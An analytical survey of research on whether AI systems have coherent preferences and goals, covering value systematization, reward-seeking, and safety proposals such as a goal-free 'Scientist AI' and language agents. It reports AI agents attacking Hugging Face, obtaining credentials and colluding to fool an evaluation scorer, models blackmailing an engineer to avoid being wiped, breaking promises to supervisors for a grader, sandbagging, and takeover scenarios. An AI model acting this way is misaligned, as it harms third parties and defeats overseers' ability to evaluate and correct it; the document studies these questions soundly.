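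Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted a utility function to each of seven models' choices among outcomes. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved among people of different countries or religions and animals of different species. The functions predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the stated preferences were highly consistent.

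Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

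Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the difference.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's text won |
|---|---|---|
| funds an outcome the model prefers | funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| urges the model to make an effort | does not urge it | 76.8% |
| calls the model "world-class" | calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
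| funds a harmful cause | names no cause | 40.5% |

Offering models an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference to their writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging them to make an effort improved it in 25. A larger difference in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. An offer to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

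In this setting, the models, like the spreadsheet that ranks lotteries, have coherent rankings but don't adjust their efforts to bring about the top-ranked outcomes. The comparison with effort instructions makes this more convincing because it shows that the models could have written better.

Other reasons could explain why a model writes equally well for both outcomes. A professional translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate with equal care for both. Developers train language models to do good work for whoever asks, so equal effort might reflect a trained standard that overrides other preferences. The models might also have doubted that any sponsor existed, but then it is hard to explain why harmful causes made their writing worse.

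That last result shows that outcomes can affect a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and they excluded outright refusals before comparing the texts. But three of their four groups of ranked outcomes contained only lives saved. A model may work less hard for something it treats as bad without distinguishing between things it treats as good.

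Preferences may also influence other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time because of the cost, and they accept that preferences might motivate models in settings they did not try.

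### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistently models fail when they try to do what someone has asked. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

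error-incoherence = variance / error.

It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its attempts are right on average, so all the error comes from variation between them.

Suppose three models write a program that has to pass two tests. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1 on both tests.

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
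|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always | never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | half the time | half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Models A and B fail equally often. A always fails in the same way, while B averages 0.5 on each test, which is 0.5 below the target, so its bias² is 0.25. Each of B's attempts scores 0.5 above or below that average, so its variance is also 0.25.

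Model C makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest error-incoherence, which follows from the definition. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its error is 1 − *p*, so its error-incoherence is *p*. A model that learns to pass a test it used to fail every time therefore becomes more "incoherent" until it passes every time. This exact relation does not hold for multiple-choice questions, where Hägele and colleagues used a different formula based on probabilities. But the example shows why error-incoherence can rise without the model becoming less reliable.

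### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Across these models and tasks, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where a model reasoned longer or took more actions.

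Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, but the two halves were about equally successful, which makes the result harder to attribute to differences in ability.

However, it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has gone wrong. This would also fit Ajayi and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning on made GPT-5.4's preferences more consistent.

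On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. On hard questions, consistent mistakes decreased faster with model size than inconsistent ones did.

Combining several attempts makes inconsistent mistakes easier to correct. Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging four cut it to about a quarter. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo a deleted file or a sent message before trying again.

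### A toy optimizer and a survey

Hägele and colleagues also built a setting with only one goal. They trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that walks downhill to the bottom of a four-dimensional valley in steps of equal length. The networks learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. The researchers then started each network at 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps by itself.

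Larger networks finished closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The setting makes this result more likely because the networks trained only on positions that the original program had reached. They had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes, so small errors could build up. The variance here reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts at one task. The networks always chose their most probable output, so they would take the same path each time from the same point.

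The survey, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023, was even smaller. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

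People may know more about the conflicting aims of a famous scientist or a large company than about those of an insect. They may also find it easier to describe an insect with one goal because it does few things. Stanovich's argument that complex minds have more trouble choosing consistently predicts the same ranking, but the survey can't show whether either idea is true of the entities themselves.

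### Missing a target and having no target

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent and won't result from pursuing a stable goal. The most serious objection is that inconsistent errors on assigned tasks may be weak evidence about goals, because a system can make unrelated mistakes while pursuing the same goal throughout. For example, a traveller who sets out for Rome three times may miss a train on the first journey, take the wrong bus on the second and lose her passport on the third.

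Consistent errors are poor evidence of a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an error-incoherence of 0, but the likely explanation is a false belief rather than a goal of misleading people.

Varied errors can serve a consistent goal. Suppose an agent wants to fail an exam without arousing suspicion, so it gives a different wrong answer each time. An examiner who measures how far its answers are from the right one will find high variance, even though every answer serves the agent's goal of failing.

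Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They needed tasks with a known target because bias is undefined without one. They did not try to uncover hidden goals. They also believe the training objectives suited their tasks reasonably well. If training rewarded the wrong thing, they would expect consistent errors to dominate as models became more capable, because a capable model would learn to do the wrong thing reliably.

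*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes a measure that doesn't require the tester to know the agent's goal. It compares how likely the agent's behaviour is under two assumptions, that the agent is nearly optimal for some randomly chosen reward and that it picks its actions at random. One version uses rewards that occur in only a few states, since an agent usually has to look further ahead to reach them. In small simulated environments, high-scoring agents tended to reach more states and spend less time repeating actions that left them in place. Such a measure could detect an agent's aim even if the agent made a different mistake on every attempt, but it has had only preliminary tests on language models.

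Error-incoherence also differs from a lack of preference coherence. The holiday agent chooses in the same cycle every time, so repeating the test would reveal no variation. An agent with a perfect ranking of outcomes may still pursue the best one clumsily. Hägele and colleagues measured something closer to how reliably a model reaches a given target. This matters for goal-directedness because an agent whose long attempts produce widely varying results will often miss its goal, whatever the goal is.

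### Agents that set out to fool their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was not designed to test goal pursuit. The research nonprofit METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents wanted the scorer to accept solutions they had obtained by cheating, and they worked together on this for several days in many different ways. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents also gave other reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared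 passwords and other credentials, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some deliberately ended their own attempts to gain information for the others, so not every agent put its own task first. This is strong evidence of goal-directedness, but it doesn't show whether any agent's preferences formed a consistent ranking. The account of motives also depends on the agents' written reasoning, and *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous" and says that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

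## Whether organising beliefs also organises goals

Physicists replaced many separate rules with a few general laws. If minds did the same with their goals, a system that organised its knowledge would tend to develop more unified goals, although this is not logically necessary. Richard Ngo's AI risk essay *Value systematization* (2023) describes how this might happen. Ngo defines value systematization as the process of an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones.

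This is closer to what Queloz calls macrosystematicity than to systematicity. But an agent that can recombine its concepts has what it needs to state a general principle, so this is the most promising route from representational systematicity to coherent goal-directedness.

### From curiosity and tools to power

One of Ngo's examples works roughly as follows.

1. Early in training, an AI comes to value several things that tend to go with high reward, such as satisfying its curiosity, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources.
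2. As it learns about the world, it forms general concepts, because they are simpler than long lists of facts and apply to new cases. One of them is the concept of power.
3. It can now represent knowledge, tools and resources as forms of power.
4. It comes to value power for its own sake, and the other three mainly as means to it.

The last step could greatly change the AI's behaviour. An AI that values tools for their own sake is reluctant to give them up, but one that values power will trade them for anything that brings more power. The new value also covers cases the old ones did not, such as whether to seek political influence.

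Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions and decides that welfare is what matters. She may then conclude that honesty is valuable only as a means, and start lying whenever it is useful.

Dietrich and colleagues' reasoner had no way to give anything up. Value systematization would provide one, because an agent that systematizes its values demotes some of them, which can end a conflict.

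However, one broad value does not guarantee coherent preferences. Suppose the AI values power, and thinks one situation gives it more power than another if it would have more of at least two of three things: knowledge, tools and resources. Its preferences can form the same cycle as the holiday agent's, even though it has a single value. To be coherent, it also needs a consistent way to weigh these forms of power against one another.

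### Simpler beliefs and simpler values

The argument depends on pressure for simplicity acting on values as it does on beliefs. Ngo points out that an agent revising its beliefs has to balance simplicity against fit with the data, while an agent revising its values has to balance it against keeping the values it already has, which he calls conservatism. The agent can adopt a simpler theory that fits all the data without losing anything, but adopting a simpler value that would lead it to act differently is a loss by the standard of its old values.

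Ngo suggests several reasons why an AI's values might become simpler. Training favours simple solutions in neural networks, and developers often strengthen this tendency to help models generalize. Developers might also reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, which would favour intentions it can explain quickly. But training also changes a network's values gradually, and developers may want those values to stay stable. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than brains.

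Simplicity does not always lead to broader values. Suppose an AI values resources in general, and its developers then train it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money earns just as much reward there, and if that value is simpler, the AI may lose the broader one. Ngo calls this value concretization. Broad values can also require more complicated plans. An agent that follows the rule "don't lie" can often apply it at once, while an agent that maximizes welfare has to work out the consequences of each possible lie.

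An agent's beliefs limit which values it can have. As Ngo notes, it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. But an agent that has concepts of power, money and human flourishing could come to value any of them, and its knowledge alone does not determine which.

### Reasons to keep several values

A commenter on Ngo's essay asks why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W, even if W explains all three. Suppose an agent cares only about Alice and Bob but makes plans that affect whole countries. It may aim for a stronger economy, but only because Alice and Bob would benefit. The agent has found a broader concept and uses it constantly, but its values haven't changed.

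Ngo replies that the old values are often too poorly defined to keep. Many people who think morality consists of rules approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but disapprove of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. They may also think it makes no moral difference whether they use a lever or their hands. Their rules then conflict, and they have no procedure for choosing between them. Ngo expects a highly capable mind to notice parts of its thinking that make no sense and correct them.

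This gives an agent a reason to settle its conflicts, but not to settle them all with one principle. Another commenter suggests that the agent could instead add an exception for each kind of case, much as chess experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions with practice. An agent that did this consistently might end up with coherent preferences and more values than it started with.

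People who profess a single principle may not act on it either. One commenter doubts that many self-described hardcore utilitarians are what they claim to be, and thinks they more often have a confused verbal part that conflicts with their other motives and sometimes suppresses them. Another says that describing someone's values simply doesn't change those values, just as drawing a map doesn't change the territory. These are only impressions, but they fit the gap that Zhou and Ackerman found between language models' stated preferences among outcomes and their effort.

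Differences among people also count against a close link between systematicity and the urge to systematize values. Ngo observes that people seldom feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. A commenter adds that even in morality the urge may be a habit of educated Westerners, who learned from science to look for general principles. If people everywhere can recombine thoughts, such as "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", but only some try to unify their values, then that ability is not enough to produce the urge.

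Values may also be hard to unify by nature. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025), Queloz considers the assumption that truths form a consistent whole and support one another. He calls this the systematicity of truth, which is a different property from recombination. Where the assumption holds, a language model can use what it has right to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz draws on philosophers who doubt that it holds for questions of value. If two maps place a town on opposite sides of a river, at least one map is wrong, but having to choose between loyalty to a friend and honesty in court does not show that either value is mistaken.

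If Queloz is right, unifying its beliefs improves an agent's predictions, but unifying its values may bring no comparable benefit. That weakens the analogy with science. However, a training process that favours simplicity could still simplify an AI's values, whether or not the result was correct, so the argument does not show that training will leave those values separate.

### Training a model on reasons

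In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a model that learns good conduct in one setting applies it in others. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer who is about to wipe it, because it has read emails revealing his affair. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in three such dilemmas after further training on different data. A token is a word or part of a word.

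| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| similar examples with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| more examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice from ordinary conversations, in which the AI had no decision of its own to make, worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit.

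This is roughly what one would expect if the advice had taught the model a general principle covering both cases. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The model misbehaved 19% of the time when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

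But the model may have learned to play a character rather than follow a principle. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma was not named Claude. A value that the model applied everywhere would not depend on the name. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models trained on such documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

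In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different broader values if the earlier documents differed. General ideas can therefore shape how a model extends its values, as Ngo's account requires. But the researchers supplied those ideas, so the experiment does not show that models unify their values unprompted.

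In other cases, training has affected only part of a model's behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with opposite results. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating, and it cheated on many other graded tasks but still refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. It could comply when they told it that such a request was a graded task.

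Qi's model seems to have had one set of standards for graded tasks and another for everything else. Value systematization would remove this kind of division. None of these experiments tested whether a model's preferences satisfied the axioms of expected utility, so although the successful ones show that good conduct can spread, they don't show that preferences become coherent.

### Reward as a common goal

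Reinforcement learning might unify an AI's goals in another way. Different training environments reward different actions, but in each one it helps to work out what the grader, the process that scores the AI's work, will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training favours this strategy. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

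They made two copies of each version and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
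|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader had more influence on later versions.

The effect may depend on the model and how its developers trained it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, that did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward on tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat.

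Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. For example, if 1,000 training attempts are divided equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward 100 times, but with 100 environments it can earn reward only 10 times. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward 1,000 times in both cases.

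### A habit that spreads through a table

A general habit can spread in this way without any systematic representation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed this with a table of 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, with a probability for each answer. They gave some answers a trait that did not affect the reward. The reward did depend on answer quality, and the trait became more common when answers with it tended to be of higher quality and rarer when they tended to be of lower quality.

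The change follows a formula that George Price developed to describe evolution. Let *s* be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how often the trait appears is

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, two of which have the trait. If a training step raises those two from 25% to 30% each and lowers the others to 20%, ω is 1.2 for answers with the trait and 0.8 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1, and the trait has indeed risen from 50% to 60%.

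Soubki and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint in a later test.

The formula has no terms for concepts or parts, and the table's entries are as separate as the robot arm's 16 labels. But the table's habit could not extend to a 513th prompt, because training on the others would leave that prompt's entries unchanged. Højmark's o3 acted on information about the grader that it had learned from documents, which such a table cannot do. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

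Even this may not require recombinable representation. A model could store what the grader rewards as a single setting, like the thermostat's target, and adjust its behaviour to match. It would need to combine information more flexibly to work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards and apply that to an unfamiliar task. Recombinable concepts would be an obvious way to do this, but the o3 experiment did not examine the model's internal representations.

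Seeking reward also unifies a model's goals only to a limited extent. A model that keeps its promises for one grader and breaks them for another has a single strategy, but its goal at any moment depends on its beliefs about who is grading. It resembles a goal-conditioned agent that fills in its own goal input and leaves it empty when there is no grader. Ngo expects further value systematization to push such an AI towards goals that still make sense outside training, when its general concepts would matter again. He accepts that the whole idea is very speculative, and the o3 experiment did not test this shift in goals.

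## Arguments about which AI architectures are dangerous

Being able to recombine what it knows would make an AI dangerous in a different way than consistently pursuing one goal would. Some well-known safety arguments draw conclusions about what a system will pursue from how it represents the world, without a premise that connects the two. Others keep the two separate but have different weaknesses.

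### Systems that only match patterns

One familiar argument is that neural networks only match patterns, so they cannot be dangerous agents. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) reports research behind a more careful version of this argument. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath, Iryna Gurevych of TU Darmstadt and their colleagues ran thousands of experiments on language models, including some with tasks that were new to the models. They concluded that the models' abilities came from memory, skill with language, and following instructions or examples in the prompt.

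1. Language models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction.
2. Systems with this limit remain predictable and controllable.
3. So language models pose no existential threat.

The first premise is about competence at new tasks, which is close to behavioural systematicity, and nothing in this version is about goals. The popular version concludes that such systems cannot be agents. This does not follow, because the robot with a table of moves heads for its corner from every cell even though it can't recombine anything. A lack of systematicity would instead limit how well a system copes when someone obstructs it in an unfamiliar way.

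The second premise is doubtful because a user can supply the instruction, and a harmful plan may need only familiar skills. The university accepts that people can misuse the models, and Gurevych warned that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

The first premise has become less plausible. TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) announced the same study under a more cautious headline, which described independent, complex thinking as "not (yet)" possible. Since then, Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents have worked together for days to fool an automatic scorer. Repairing the argument would require identifying a limit that current systems still have and explaining why it rules out catastrophic harm.

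### From general thinking to a utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is the best-known defender of the view that sufficiently capable thinking ends in the pursuit of a utility function. His main reason, which is about choices rather than representations, is that agents not maximizing expected utility follow strategies that other strategies beat. Shah and Grace debated this claim, which does not confuse systematicity with coherence.

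Another argument for the same conclusion starts from general, structured thinking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains its first steps in his report *Scheming AIs*, and the sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* identifies assumptions that the later steps require.

1. Developers want AIs that can do many tasks and overcome new obstacles.
2. Explicit reasoning about means and ends suits this better than rules of thumb that work only in familiar conditions.
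3. So capable AIs will have a general ability to plan.
4. They will use it to pursue outcomes that they value in every context, even after the current task ends.
5. They will choose among those outcomes as if they had a single utility function.

Carlsmith supports the third step by pointing out that people can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first try. He calls this ability a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine". But if anyone can repurpose it, its goals can come from outside, as they do for a goal-conditioned agent. The fourth step therefore replaces being able to plan for any goal with having lasting goals.

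Carlsmith also qualifies the second step. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules would fail in another market. AIs have limited computing power and training, so he expects even somewhat superhuman ones to rely partly on such rules.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* divides goal-directedness into "internal coherence" and "behavioural flexibility". A system is internally coherent if its parts push towards the same end in a given set of environments, and behaviourally flexible if it can get round obstacles to that end. A cactus is coherent but not flexible, because it grows spines that protect it from animals even when it is in a greenhouse. A system whose goals change could be flexible without being coherent. Neither property is the same as having preferences that satisfy the axioms.

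The essay predicts that developers will train AIs to have both, because they want a model that serves its user and copes when its code fails to run. But a model can serve each user without having a goal that lasts from one user to the next.

Training might still produce lasting goals. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that a model may first learn rough stand-ins for what its developers want and then learn about its own training, and that training may then turn the stand-ins into long-term goals. One reason he gives is that "achieve X" is a simpler goal than "achieve X until Friday". Another is that a great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, and few of them match human values. Ajeya Cotra describes a different scenario, in which human raters sometimes reward dishonest answers by mistake, so training favours a model that works out what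 will earn reward and may later seize control of the reward itself.

Either account would supply the fourth step, as would Ngo's value systematization. But these are all claims about training, and they do not follow from an AI having structured thought. The fifth step needs an additional premise, about how the AI weighs its goals against one another, because the holiday agent's rule could rank the outcomes of plans just as it ranks packages.

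In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer but has a different objective from the one its developers used. The planner that builds a tower of blocks fits the definition, but a table of moves that builds the same tower does not. The definition doesn't require the objective to have recombinable parts, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring option will choose transitively. The definition also excludes any network whose goals emerge from many separate habits, however effectively the network pursues them, so proving that a network performs no internal search does not prove that it is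 safe.

### A scientist without goals

If knowledge and goals are separable, developers might build AI systems that have knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model generates causal theories and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The theories consist of logical statements, and Bengio and colleagues expect the system to prefer compact ones, which will probably be more abstract and compositional. The design thus aims at something like systematic representation.

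1. An AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals.
2. A system that only estimates probabilities has no goals and few ways to act.
3. Such a system can still be intelligent enough to help scientists and to check the plans of other AIs.
4. So it is a safer thing to build than a highly intelligent agent, and it keeps many of the benefits.

This argument treats systematicity and coherence as distinct, and it would fail if systematicity guaranteed coherence. It requires a system to have no goals at all, which is a stronger condition than incoherence. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that sorts images into two classes according to the evidence has no such preference. It would acquire one if its designers made it weight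 one class twice as heavily as the other.

Bengio and colleagues accept the obvious objection that someone could add a goal to a Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. The combined system would be an agent even though the Scientist AI inside it still had no goals, just as a planner becomes goal-directed when someone gives it an objective. A better world model would also make the combined system a more capable agent.

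Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail. The guardrail would estimate the risk of each question and answer, and block any whose risk exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures are not enough without laws, treaties and good security. For example, a thief who copied the system could leave out the guardrail.

Goals might also arise without anyone adding them. Suppose customers will empty a bank if a trusted forecast gives it a high chance of failing. Forecasts of 95% and 2% could then both prove accurate, because each would help cause the outcome it predicted. If several answers are equally accurate, a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives.

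To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. But the question must not contradict what the system knows. The probability of *A* given *B* is

*P*(*A* | *B*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / *P*(*B*).

If *B* is impossible, a probability conditional on *B* is zero divided by zero, so the system could give any answer without making an error. Bengio and colleagues also want a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world, and a system that keeps no memory between questions.

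It is uncertain whether a powerful system would stay free of goals under these conditions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the inference methods only on specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. The argument needs evidence from much larger systems and a reason to expect that people will not turn them into agents.

### Reading an agent's plans

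Another proposal is to make agents' goals readable, on the assumption that people will build agents. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) discusses "language agents", programs that reason with a language model and store their beliefs, desires and plans as English sentences in files. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) explains how a sentence comes to function as a belief, desire or plan. The program gives the model the agent's stored goals and memories, asks it for a plan, and acts on the plan.

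Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Joon Park and colleagues. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions.

1. A language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are English sentences in its files.
2. Those sentences determine what the agent does.
3. So people can set its goals by writing them and discover its plans by reading them.
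4. This makes it easier to align, and easier to stop, than an agent that learned its goals from rewards.
5. So building language agents instead of other agents lowers the risk of losing control of AI.

Rewards often fail to capture what designers intend. Engineers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. Other researchers trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with few keys. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected them for their own sake. Designers can tell a language agent in words that its goal is to open chests, and its language model already contains the information that spare keys don't help.

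Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the benefit with Carlsmith's earlier estimate of the chance of catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence. Each step in the estimate assumes the ones before it.

| Step | Carlsmith | With a large reduction | With a small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build systems that rarely seek power than similar ones that seek it more often | 40% | 4% | 20% |
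| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

These figures express a judgement, not a measurement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe that language agents make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely. Most of the nearly fortyfold difference between the last two totals comes from whether that is taken to mean a reduction of 90% or 50%. In reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini has also stressed that the claim is about loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

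The argument relies on compositional representation. A language agent has something like Fodor's language of thought, stored in a text file, so a developer can combine familiar words into a goal that no agent has had before. But on Fodor's account, a sentence is a desire only because of what it does, so the second premise needs separate support. A language model determines how the sentences affect the agent's actions, and it is as hard to interpret as any other large network.

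Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model that has its own goals and writes a party plan that secretly serves them. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and because it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in files that people can read. That reply is much weaker now, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to find out how an evaluation scored them, so they had a good deal of information about their situation. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay also notes that Paul Christiano, who worked on a similar design, worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed defences with significant drawbacks.

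Models can also give misleading reasons. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave the answer a prompt hinted at, then justified it without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make this mistake when they tried similar prompts. But an agent that reads email or web pages will process plenty of biased text. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives a different reason for doubt, since models wrote no better when the prompt promised an outcome they had said they preferred.

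Experiments can test whether the text controls the behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. An experimenter could replace "plan a party" with "start a book club" and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. However, an agent with a hidden second aim could pass this test by starting the book club and using it to pursue that aim. The argument therefore needs evidence that the written goals affect the agent's behaviour and that no unwritten goal does.

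Even if the text controls what the agent does, it may not give the agent coherent preferences. "Keep the party cheap" and "invite everyone" can conflict, and the language model may resolve the conflict differently each day.

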